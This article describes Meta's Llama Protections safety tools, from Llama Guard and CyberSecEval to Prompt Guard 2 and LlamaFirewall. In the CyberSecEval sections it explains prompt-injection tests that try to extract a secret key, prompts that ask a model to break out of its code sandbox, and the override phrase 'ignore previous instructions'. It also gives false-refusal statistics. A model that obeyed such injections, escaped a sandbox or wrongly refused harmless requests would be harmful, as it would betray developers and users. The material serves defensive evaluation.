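# Meta's Llama Protections Page: Its Tools, Its Versions and the Duties It Gives Developers

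## Open weights and the first Purple Llama page, 2023

Llama Protections is a web page where Meta offers safety tools to people who build products on its Llama language models. Meta opened the page in December 2023 as Purple Llama, later renamed it Trust and Safety, and has called it Llama Protections since 2025. The 2026 version includes downloadable filters, a suite of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval, a guide for developers and a list of about twenty partner organisations. Meta warns there that no single guardrail prevents every risk, and advises developers to combine its filters with others.

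Meta leaves the running of these tools to other people because of the way it distributes Llama.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the mathematical parameters that turn its inputs into outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download a Llama model, run it on their own computers and modify it.

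A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access through an API, which sends each customer's prompts to the company's own servers. The company can therefore filter prompts and replies, keep logs, close abusive accounts or withdraw the model. Meta can do none of these things once someone has downloaded Llama. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot access, view or use a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the developer publishes them or gives them to Meta. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also host Llama models, and they are better placed than Meta to monitor how those models are used.

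Release is also final, since nobody can recall weights that other people have copied. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can switch off any safety tool that sits outside the model, and can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) until its refusals disappear. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned for this purpose are already in circulation. Open models face this tampering in addition to jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training), which work on closed models too.

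Suppose a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on a Llama model, and a customer asks it how to get an illegal gun. If the model refuses because Meta trained it to, that is model-level safety. The shop can also add one filter that blocks harmful messages before they reach the model and another that blocks harmful replies before they reach the customer. These filters are system-level safeguards. The shop needs the second one because a harmless question sometimes draws a harmful answer. The shop chooses and tunes both filters and can remove them, so they help a deploying developer (the person or company that builds a product on Llama) who wants a safe product, but do nothing against someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

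### The guide that came with Llama 2

Meta's advice to developers came before its tools. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) appeared that July with Llama 2, the first Llama model that businesses could use commercially. It makes developers "responsible for assessing risks" in whatever they build, and it divides the building into four stages:

1. Determine the use case. Customer support is the first example on Meta's list. The developer works out how the product could affect its users and other people.
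2. Fine-tune for the product. The developer writes a content policy, prepares data that represent the intended users, trains the model and evaluates it, partly by red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults.
3. Address risks at the input and output level. This is where the shop's two filters belong.
4. Build in transparency and reporting. The developer tells users that they are talking to an AI, gives them a way to flag bad answers, and reviews what they flag.

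The third stage adds controls on inputs and outputs, because Meta expected that safeguards trained into a model would work imperfectly even after rigorous testing and that some people would get round them. For inputs, it suggested blocking certain prompts or answering them with a fixed reply, though this limits the user's freedom somewhat. For outputs, a blocklist of forbidden phrases is easy to compile but ignores context, and a term that is sexually suggestive in one setting may be medical in another. A classifier, a model that sorts text by its meaning, works better but is harder to build. The guide listed three ready-made options, none designed for Llama: Microsoft's Azure content filter, a list of rude words on GitHub and a sensitive-topics classifier from a chatbot research project.

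A month later Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programming. Meta also added an addendum to the August edition of its *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) that asked developers to study the danger that code models would write malware on request or introduce vulnerable code by accident. By the end of the summer, Meta had told developers to filter text and test code but had given them few tools for either.

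### The launch of 7 December 2023

Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) describes Purple Llama as an umbrella project for open safety tools and tests. Its first two releases were Llama Guard, a model that filters inputs and outputs, and CyberSecEval, a benchmark for the cybersecurity risks of language models. By then, Meta had counted more than 100 million downloads of Llama models.

The "Purple" in Purple Llama comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. Purple teaming combines the two, and Meta argued that generative AI needs both. The first releases loosely fit this idea, since CyberSecEval tests models for weaknesses and Llama Guard blocks bad text.

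Meta named more than twenty partners for Purple Llama, including AMD, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. Many had already been partners in the Llama 2 launch. The announcement specifies no task for most of them beyond helping to improve the tools and make them available. Two benchmark projects, Papers With Code and HELM, were to add the new tests to their own collections. In SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces Purple Llama initiative to promote responsible and safe generative AI* (2023), Constellation Research analyst Andy Thurai pointed out that four of these partners, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had not joined the AI Alliance, a new industry group that Meta was helping to lead.

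Meta promised permissive licences for research and commercial use, but the two releases came on different terms. CyberSecEval carries the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. According to the project's GitHub description, *Purple Llama*, Llama Guard came under the Llama 2 Community License, the same licence as the model it was built from. That licence comes with an Acceptable Use Policy, which lists forbidden uses.

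Joseph Spisak, Meta's director of product management for generative AI, said in Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) that there was "no real ground truth" for evaluating such models. He said a community would have to help standardise the work.

### How the original Llama Guard works

Llama Guard is a guard model: a separate model whose only job is to classify text as safe or unsafe. Moderation services of this kind already existed for online comments and posts. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, gave several reasons why those fitted chatbots badly. Each enforced one fixed policy, developers could reach them only through an API and so could not retrain them, and none treated the user's message and the AI's reply as separate things to judge. The Meta team's solution was to take an ordinary language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and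 train it to do moderation as a reading task. One check runs as follows:

1. The developer's software assembles a prompt for Llama Guard in four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, a numbered list of unsafe categories with a description of each, the conversation itself, and the required format of the answer.
2. Llama Guard reads all this and produces one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to that word doubles as a score, so a developer can set a stricter or looser threshold.
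3. If the word is "unsafe", a second line gives the code of each category that the text violates.
4. The developer's software acts on the verdict, for instance by withholding the reply.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and an AI advises stealing one from the zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe but the answer unsafe, with the code for criminal planning.

The list of categories, called the hazard taxonomy, originally had six: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Because the list is part of the prompt, a developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. To train for this flexibility, the team took some examples, deleted the category that the text violated, and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge by the list in the prompt.

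The team built its training and test data from opening prompts in a dataset collected by Anthropic, another AI company. It generated replies with an internal Llama model, and Meta's own red team labeled both the prompts and the replies. The result was 13,997 prompts with replies, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The categories are very uneven, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on self-harm, so the test portion has only about two dozen self-harm prompts.

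Inan and colleagues also used two public test sets: 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had published to evaluate its own moderation service, and ToxicChat, about 10,000 samples from real conversations between users and AI. They compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's service and with Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. About half the prompts in Meta's own set are unsafe, so random guessing would score roughly 0.5 on it.

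| Filter | Meta's test set, prompts | Meta's test set, replies | OpenAI's test set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test set is partly due to the labels, which follow Meta's own taxonomy. OpenAI's service had no category for weapons, so its score of 0.035 on weapons prompts mostly reflects a difference of policy. On OpenAI's data, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher until the team added two to four examples per category to Llama Guard's prompt, which raised its score to 0.872. ToxicChat is the fairest of the comparisons because none of the three filters had been trained on it. Llama Guard led there too, but by a much smaller margin, and all three filters scored far lower. For a developer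 in 2023 who wanted to know how the filter would do on their own users' messages, Llama Guard's 0.626 on ToxicChat was a better guide than its 0.945 on Meta's test set.

Microsoft's Azure filter and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave no probabilities, so the team compared them with Llama Guard at a single threshold on Meta's own test set. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. On prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.872, GPT-4 0.816 and Azure 0.623. At this threshold Llama Guard caught 86% of the unsafe prompts, missing about one in seven even on Meta's own data. GPT-4 caught 95% but raised many more false alarms.

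All of Llama Guard's fine-tuning data were in English, and the team did not guarantee that it would work well in other languages. They also warned that Llama Guard might be vulnerable to prompt injection because it is a language model. In such an attack, the text given to the model to process contains instructions that it then follows. They did not measure how often these attacks succeed.

### The first CyberSecEval

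*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) measured both dangers from the August addendum in seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families.

The team wrote a scanner, the Insecure Code Detector, to catch accidental vulnerabilities. Its 189 rules cover 50 known bad practices in eight programming languages. They ran it over open-source code to find insecure code written by people, and made a test from each instance. Some tests gave the model the ten lines before the insecure one and asked it to continue, while others described the code in plain language and asked the model to write it. The scanner then checked the result. On average, the models produced insecure code in 30% of cases. Code Llama's 34-billion-parameter instruction model, the most capable coder of the Llama models in the study, did so in 25%.

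Every test started from a point where a human had written insecure code, so the 30% doesn't measure the rate in everyday programming. The team also labelled 50 outputs per language by hand and found that 96% of the outputs the scanner flagged were insecure, but that it caught only 79% of the insecure code. If those rates hold across all the tests, the true figure for them was closer to 36%.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that better coding models tended to write more insecure code, and they suspected that such models learn bad habits from their training data along with good ones. Part of the pattern may come from how they measured code quality. They scored output by how closely it resembled the original human code, which contained the insecure practice, so a model that reproduced the original faithfully would score well on quality and badly on security.

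To test for deliberate misuse, the team wrote 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Two Llama-family models judged whether each answer would help an attacker. By that measure, the models complied with 53% of requests on average (one passage of the paper gives 52%), and the Code Llama models complied more often than the general Llama 2 models. The team also checked 465 answers by hand. Of the answers the judges had marked as helpful to an attacker, 94% were, and the judges identified 84% of all the helpful answers. These results are for 2023 models, now several generations old, and are not estimates for current ones.

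Neither half of the benchmark tested prompt injection. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, the programmer Simon Willison said he thought this was the launch's most important omission. He found the term only once in the material, in the Responsible Use Guide, which defined it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is closer to a jailbreak. He suspected that Meta's researchers, like everyone else, had no idea how to fix the problem. Meta did add prompt-injection tests to later versions of CyberSecEval. Each later version extended the earlier tests instead of replacing them, as *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) records for the first three versions.

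## The page through Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 2024

In 2024 Meta renamed the Purple Llama page Trust and Safety. The April 2024 edition of its Responsible Use Guide links to an address ending in "purple-llama", and the July edition links to one ending in "trust-and-safety". No archived copy of either page has turned up, so the links give only a rough date for the change of address. The title that visitors saw may have changed at a different time.

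Meta had already used the new name as a description at the December 2023 launch, when it talked about "open trust and safety". The April guide used the same phrase for the project but still linked to the Purple Llama address. The project's GitHub repository kept the name Purple Llama. Meta's *Open Approach to Trust & Safety* (2025), a video about the tools, still had the newer name in April 2025.

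The tools changed more than the name did, because Meta brought out a new set with each major Llama release.

| Date | Llama release | Guard model | New filter | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2023 | – | Llama Guard | – | CyberSecEval |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Code Shield | CyberSecEval 2 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard | CyberSecEval 3 |

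### Llama Guard 2 and the MLCommons taxonomy

Llama Guard 2 works like the original but uses a new list of hazard categories. Meta (2024) explained in *Introducing Meta Llama 3* that the list came from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics known for its tests of computing speed. Meta hoped that using this list would help an industry standard emerge.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had set out the taxonomy only days earlier. The 13 categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, defamation and elections. Several Meta employees were among the paper's many authors. Unlike Meta's first list of six, the taxonomy has no separate categories for guns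 or drugs, and it adds several legal and political subjects.

A shared list makes filters easier to compare, because it removes mismatches like the missing weapons category that had lowered OpenAI's score in Meta's 2023 tests. But the list was a draft, and Vidgen and colleagues had tests for only seven of its 13 categories. They warned readers not to use the benchmark to judge real systems. Meta adopted the categories but not the tests, so the warning doesn't apply directly to Llama Guard 2. The categories later changed, however. *AILuminate* (2025), version 1.0 of the benchmark, has 12 and merges elections into specialized advice.

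### Code Shield

Code Shield scans code that a model has just written for security holes and can block it before it reaches a production system. A guard model that looks only for harmful text will miss these holes. Code Shield's scanner is the Insecure Code Detector from the first CyberSecEval, and in Code Shield it covers seven programming languages.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage scan. The first stage takes about 60 milliseconds to look for worrying patterns, and is enough in 90% of cases. If it finds a worrying pattern, a more thorough scan follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds.

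Meta itself was already using Code Shield. In *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) reported that the tool had stopped tens of thousands of potentially insecure suggestions from an internal coding model that year. It did not say how many suggestions the model made in total, or how many of the blocked ones were insecure.

Wan and colleagues give the same accuracy figures for the detector as the 2023 study, so roughly a fifth of insecure code would get through. The CyberSecEval coding tests can't show what Code Shield misses, because they use the same detector to decide which code is insecure. Wan and colleagues advise developers to run other security checks before shipping the code.

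### CyberSecEval 2

The first CyberSecEval had no tests for prompt injection. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, added some. Each test has three parts:

1. A system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In one example it contains a secret key and forbids the model to reveal it.
2. An input that attacks those instructions, for instance by telling the model to forget them and asking for the key.
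3. A question for a second model, which acts as judge: does the response contain the key?

The attacks use 15 techniques, such as writing the request in Morse code, posing as a system administrator or hiding the request in a lot of other text. Between 26% and 41% of the attacks succeeded against each model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. The team left out attacks that unfold over several messages or that a computer optimizes, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* also notes that the paper contains no statistic on how well its raters agreed.

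Another 500 prompts concern code interpreters, which let a model run the programs it writes. The prompts ask the model to misuse the interpreter, for example by breaking out of the closed environment in which it runs. The models complied with 13% to 47% of these requests.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on tests like these. Bhatt and colleagues therefore introduced the false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for harmful. They measured it with borderline requests, such as asking for help scanning a network's ports, which both attackers and the network's own administrators do. Many of the models answered most of the borderline requests while still refusing most of the real attacks.

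### Llama Guard 3

With Llama 3.1, Meta added a 405-billion-parameter model, support for eight languages, and training in the use of tools such as web search and a code interpreter. It designed Llama Guard 3 to match these new capabilities. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the filter moderates text in eight languages and handles search and code-interpreter calls. Meta trained it on all 13 MLCommons categories and added a fourteenth, code-interpreter abuse.

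*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, measures how the Llama Guard 3 filter changes the 405B model's rates of false refusals and of violations, meaning responses that broke the team's safety policy. The team compared the unfiltered model with the same model when Llama Guard 3 checked only prompts, only responses, or both.

| Language | Violations, responses only | False refusals, responses only | Violations, both | False refusals, both |
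|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −50% | +10% | −60% | +27% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |

With both checks on, violations fell by 65% on average across the eight languages, and false refusals rose by roughly 45%. These are relative changes. In English, false refusals roughly doubled, so a model that wrongly refused 4 harmless prompts in 100 without the checks would refuse about 8 with them.

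Most of the extra refusals come from checking prompts. In English, checking responses alone removed nearly as many violations as checking both, with about a quarter of the added refusals. A developer who wants only one check is usually better off checking responses. Self-harm is an exception, since checking English prompts cut those violations by 62% and checking responses by only 31%.

The filter was also much less effective in some languages than in others. About half of the Italian and Thai violations remained even with both checks. In a separate test of response classification, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of safe English responses but almost 18% of safe responses involving tools. Nobody outside Meta can check the violation and refusal figures, because the safety benchmarks are internal. The paper gives this as its reason for not naming competitors' models.

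For the new code-interpreter category, Wan and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 reduced compliance with their malicious prompts to zero. The unfiltered 405B model's compliance is less clear, since they put it at 1% and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts it at 10.4%. Wan and colleagues still expected real attackers to find ways past the filter, and advised developers to isolate the interpreter securely first.

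The filter was less effective against requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking both prompts and responses cut the 405B model's violations by about half, but the false refusal rate on borderline security questions reached 10%. That rate was 2% when the filter checked only responses.

### Prompt Guard

A prompt injection need not contain anything that Llama Guard would call harmful. A line in a web page that tells an assistant to forward its user's emails may be quite courteous. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to take control of the model, whatever their subject. It is a small classifier of 86 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3, and it gives each text one of three labels. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), the blog post that accompanied Llama 3.1, lists them:

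- **Benign** is the label for ordinary text.
- **Injection** means that data from an untrusted source contain instructions meant for the model.
- **Jailbreak** means that the text is trying to override the model's safety features.

Prompt Guard processes only the text it is checking, not the developer's instructions, so it cannot detect when a request breaks a particular product's rules. Meta recommended that developers fine-tune it on examples from their own application.

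Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a collection that Meta had not used in training, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. Wan and colleagues call indirect injections, which are hidden in other text, the largest realistic security risk for applications built on language models, and they advise developers to scan every outside document that the model reads. At the setting they chose, however, Prompt Guard caught only 71.4% of these injections, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs.

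### CyberSecEval 3

The third version of the benchmark covers eight risks. Four concern the people who build and use applications, and mostly continue the earlier tests. The other four concern third parties whom an attacker might harm with a model's help:

- **Spear phishing**, or deceiving a particular person by message. Llama 3 405B talked to victims played by another language model. Four human graders gave its persuasion an average of 2.62 on a five-point scale, against 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, but they looked at only ten cases per model.
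- **Help for human hackers.** Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine and then an hour on a different one with the 405B model as well. The model made no statistically significant difference to how many succeeded. Results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect.
- **Autonomous attacks.** The 405B model tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on a test machine. It found open ports and running services, but never broke in.
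- **Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.** The 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23%, though only on toy programs.

Meta concluded that Llama 3.1 405B gave attackers no meaningful advantage. The tests probably understate what the model could do, because they used it with little supporting software. Wan and colleagues cite Naptime, a system that lets a model work through a security problem in many steps. With it, ChatGPT and Gemini models scored up to 20 times better on CyberSecEval 2. Such gains matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, since anyone can add such software after release and Meta can't withdraw the model. The results also apply only to 2024 models, which newer ones have long overtaken.

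### What changed in the guide

Meta kept the four stages of the Responsible Use Guide through all these releases and rearranged the material around them. The April edition ended with an addendum on Code Llama. In July Meta replaced the addendum with a three-part chapter on the capabilities of Llama 3.1.

In the part on tool calls, Meta explains that a tool can pass poisoned text to the model and that the model can write malicious queries for the tool. Meta recommends Llama Guard for checking text that a tool brings in and Prompt Guard for catching jailbreaks, and notes that tools which produce images or sound need other safeguards. In the part on languages, Meta warns that a model may write in a language for which nobody has properly tested its safety, and suggests filtering out unsupported languages. In the part on coding, Meta reworks the April addendum and adds Llama Guard as a recommended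 filter alongside Code Shield.

Meta also dropped two pages. One covered filters and tests from Meta and other organisations. The other listed where to report risky outputs, security bugs and violations of the Acceptable Use Policy.

In the July guide, Meta also announced that its Llama 3.1 reference implementations would come with a "default safety configuration" that developers could customize. These implementations are code that shows how to run Llama as part of a complete system, and Meta built Llama Guard 3 into them as a filter that developers can remove. Developers who download only the weights get no filter unless they add one.

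In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, which included two small text models designed to run on devices and the first Llama models that could interpret images. Meta added a chapter on images to the guide. The chapter recommends a vision version of Llama Guard and filters to stop people uploading illegal pictures. For text, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes a guard model with one billion parameters that uses the same 13 MLCommons categories.

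Meta kept the faulty definition of prompt injection that Simon Willison had complained about in December 2023 through these edits. The April, July and September 2024 editions all contain the same sentence about "attempts to circumvent content restrictions".

Other people at Meta defined prompt injection correctly. On the day Llama 3 came out, Bhatt and colleagues explained that the danger comes from mixing untrusted text with a developer's trusted instructions, and compared this to older attacks that mix data with code. In its July blog post, Meta defined prompt injections as untrusted data that try to make a model carry out unintended instructions. Meta most likely just copied the guide's old text into new editions, since the September edition's table of contents still lists an overview of Llama 3.1.

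A developer who relied on the guide's definition would watch for attacks in what users type, but the more serious ones arrive in the documents and web pages that the product reads. The July chapter on tools mentions poisoned text but doesn't call it prompt injection. In the September chapter on images, Meta finally used the term for instructions hidden in a picture, six pages after the old definition.

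## From Trust and Safety to Llama Protections, 2025 and 2026

The page had its present name by 29 April 2025. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) sent developers to "Meta's Llama Protections page" for a new set of tools. These accompanied Llama 4, which Meta had released earlier that month. The announcement gives no reason for the new name.

Meta renamed its Responsible Use Guide the *Developer Use Guide* with Llama 4. In April 2026 the guide's web page had the new name in its heading, but the browser tab still showed "Responsible Use Guide". The page also had a passage on Meta's "investment in open trust and safety". The Llama 4 edition adds advice on models that reason before answering and on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

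### The page in May 2026

Under "Our approach", Meta says open release lets everyone benefit from generative AI, and it offers its system-level safeguards as the way to do this responsibly. The next part of the page links to the guard models, the original Llama Guard paper and sample code for connecting the filters to a model.

It also contains the page's most important advice, which is to check everything that enters or leaves a model against the developer's own content guidelines. Meta warns that there is "no one-size-fits-all guardrail detection to prevent all risks". Each filter a developer adds also blocks some harmless text, and the page lists no error rates to help a developer decide how many to use.

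Most of the text describes CyberSecEval, now in its fourth version, but it gives no results for any model. The prompt-injection tests now use images as well as text.

The page ends by naming 21 partners, "and many more to come". In May 2026 it still described the AI Alliance as "newly formed", although that group dates from December 2023. The newer names are the security company CrowdStrike, which helped to build part of CyberSecEval 4, and three companies in the Llama Defenders Program.

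### Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 checks both text and images, a job that Meta had split between two guard models. It has 12 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout.

Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that some of its layers contain several parallel sub-networks, or experts. Each of these layers has one shared expert, sixteen routed experts, and a router that selects which of the sixteen to use. According to project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card on Hugging Face, Meta deleted the routers and routed experts and kept the shared expert. The result was a smaller, ordinary model that uses every parameter on every input.

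Meta fine-tuned the smaller model without repeating any of Scout's general training. It used the data behind the two Llama Guard 3 models that the new model replaces, and added examples in more languages and examples with several images, usually two to five. About three quarters of the training data was text only.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how the guard model reads a picture:

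1. Software divides the picture into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture so that the model also gets an overall view.
2. The tiles become tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. They go into the conversation at the point where the user sent the picture.
3. Llama Guard 4 reads the picture and the words together, and gives its verdict in the same form as earlier versions.

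Reading the image and text together matters because a photograph of a kitchen knife is harmless with a question about sharpening it, but not with a question about hurting someone. The fourteen categories are the same as in Llama Guard 3, and the code-interpreter abuse category applies only to text.

Meta designed the model to judge pictures only when they come with text, which should be in English. The model also doesn't support checks on AI-generated pictures. A product that accepts uploads can't easily keep these out, so its developer needs another filter for them. The model card also recommends more complex systems for products where defamation, intellectual property or elections are a serious concern, since judging those categories can require up-to-date facts.

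The card compares Llama Guard 4 with its predecessors on a test set that Meta built. It reports recall (the share of harmful replies caught) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless replies wrongly flagged), with changes in percentage points.

| Test | Recall | Change from Llama Guard 3 | False-positive rate | Change from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | +4 | 11% | −3 |
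| Text in seven other languages | 43% | −2 | 3% | −1 |
| One image | 41% | +10 | 9% | 0 |
| Several images | 61% | +20 | 9% | −1 |

The comparison overstates the improvement with several images, because the older vision model could accept only one image and Meta gave it just the last one in each conversation. In languages other than English, Llama Guard 4 missed more than half of the harmful replies, slightly more than the model it replaced.

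### What the error rates mean for a product

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 messages in English, 1% of them harmful, and Llama Guard 4 checks each one at the rates in the table.

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Blocked | 690 | 10,890 |
| Let through | 310 | 88,110 |

The filter catches 690 harmful messages, misses 310 and wrongly blocks 10,890 harmless ones. Users see far fewer harmful messages than they would without it, but only about one in 17 blocked messages is harmful. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many mistakes. If 10% of the messages were harmful, the filter would catch 6,900 and still wrongly block 9,900.

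The rates come from Meta's in-house test set and apply to checks on a model's replies, not on users' prompts. They are averages that weight 13 hazard categories equally, whereas a real product might see many messages about medical advice and almost none about chemical weapons. The copy of the card from project-free-llama does not describe how Meta chose the harmless replies. If many of them were borderline cases, which is common in safety tests, the filter would make fewer mistakes in everyday conversation than in the test.

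Llama Guard 3's measured false-positive rate depends heavily on the test. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models reported 4% on English replies, while the comparison in the new card implies about 14%. At 4%, the filter in the example would wrongly block 3,960 messages instead of 10,890. Developers therefore have to measure the rate on their own product's traffic. They can then raise the threshold for blocking, or send flagged messages to a second check instead of blocking them.

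### Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall

Prompt Guard 2 labels text as either benign or malicious. The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. The new model still screens for both but no longer distinguishes them, a change that Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* calls a simplification. Meta's example of an attack, an order to ignore previous instructions and explain how to do something unsafe, is more obvious than many real ones. It scores 1.000, while "Hello, world!" scores 0.001.

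Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. Meta trained the 86-million-parameter version on attacks in English and other languages. The 22-million-parameter version cuts delay and computing costs by up to 75%, and suits developers who handle only English and can accept a slightly lower detection rate. In its announcement, Meta says the larger version detects attacks better than the first Prompt Guard, but gives no detection rates.

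Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at once, or a few hundred words. Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. An attack split across two segments might look harmless in each, so overlapping the segments would be sensible.

LlamaFirewall coordinates several filters. In a single task, a coding assistant might read a web page that contains a prompt injection, write an insecure program, or make a risky transfer of data to a plug-in, an outside service that the model can call. Meta already had Prompt Guard to check the web page and Code Shield to check the program, but developers had to connect them. LlamaFirewall can run such checks together, and Meta says it also detects risky interactions with plug-ins.

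### Tools for security teams

The rest of the April 2025 release was mainly for people who defend computer systems, whether or not they build anything on Llama. Earlier versions of CyberSecEval measured the harm that a model might do or help with. CyberSecEval 4 adds two benchmarks for how well AI can help defenders:

- **AutoPatchBench** tests whether an AI system can repair security vulnerabilities automatically, before an attacker exploits them. It covers native code, which runs directly on a computer's processor.
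- **CyberSOCEval**, built with CrowdStrike, covers the work of a security operations center, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The AI has to reason about security incidents, recognise malicious activity in system logs, and draw conclusions from reports about known threats.

The Llama Defenders Program gives selected organisations what Meta calls "open, early-access, and closed AI solutions". One is a tool that Meta uses internally to label sensitive documents and has put on GitHub. An organisation can use the labels to restrict who sees a document, or to keep it out of the collection that an AI system searches for answers.

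The program also has two audio detectors meant to catch scams and other fraud, one for AI-generated speech and one for hidden watermarks. AT&T, Bell Canada and the customer-service software company Zendesk were the first to work them into their systems, and other organisations had to ask Meta for information. This limited access was a change from December 2023, when Meta presented Purple Llama as a project for open tools. It may have a practical benefit, because a scammer with a copy of a detector could keep altering a recording until it passed, though Meta does not give this as its reason.

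### Muse Spark and the new site

On 8 April 2026, Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, in *Introducing Muse Spark*. Unlike Llama, the model was closed, and DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* described it as a pivot away from open weights.

Because Muse Spark is a closed model, Meta can do much of the safety work that it leaves to developers with Llama. It monitors the model's live traffic with automated systems to find unexpected problems and fix them quickly. Meta had reason to do this, because its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that, before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the "high risk" category of Meta's own framework. Meta added several layers of protection before releasing the model in its Meta AI assistant.

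Llama's web pages moved from their own site to the AI section of Meta's general developer site between late May and August 2026. Links to the new section from Meta's research pages carry a tag dated 24 July 2026, so it was probably live by then. The Llama 3 version of Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* now gives the new site as the place to find its latest text.

The menus and footers show what the move did to Llama Protections.

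| | Llama site, May 2026 | Developer site, August 2026 | Developer site, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the top menu | Llama 4, Llama 3 | Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.1, Muse Glimmer, Llama 4, Llama 3 | Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Glimmer, Muse Image, Muse Voice Transcribe, Llama 4, Llama 3 |
| Llama Protections in the top menu | Yes, under "Safety" | Yes, under "Safety" | Yes, under "Safety" |
| Llama Protections in the footer | Yes | No | No |

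The old site's footer had a separate group of links for Llama Protections, to an overview, the Defenders Program and the guide. The new footer links to products, models, documentation and legal terms, but not to safety tools. The top menu still has the same three links, and they are the only entries under "Safety", even though Muse models now come first in the list of models. Meta's *Llama 4* page also has a panel that links to the protection tools and the Defenders Program. On the September home page, Meta promotes Muse and mentions Llama Protections only in the menu.

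The tools had also fallen behind the models. In August 2026, Meta's documentation still listed Llama Guard 4, then sixteen months old, as the current guard model, and no successor has appeared since.

### The open Muse models

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model made from Muse Spark by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for coding, document analysis and personal assistants that run on the user's own computer. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

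The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives developers much the same advice as Llama's guides did. Meta strongly recommends deploying the model as part of a larger system with additional guardrails, and tells developers to do their own safety testing for their application and languages. For agents, it suggests having a person confirm any action that can't be undone.

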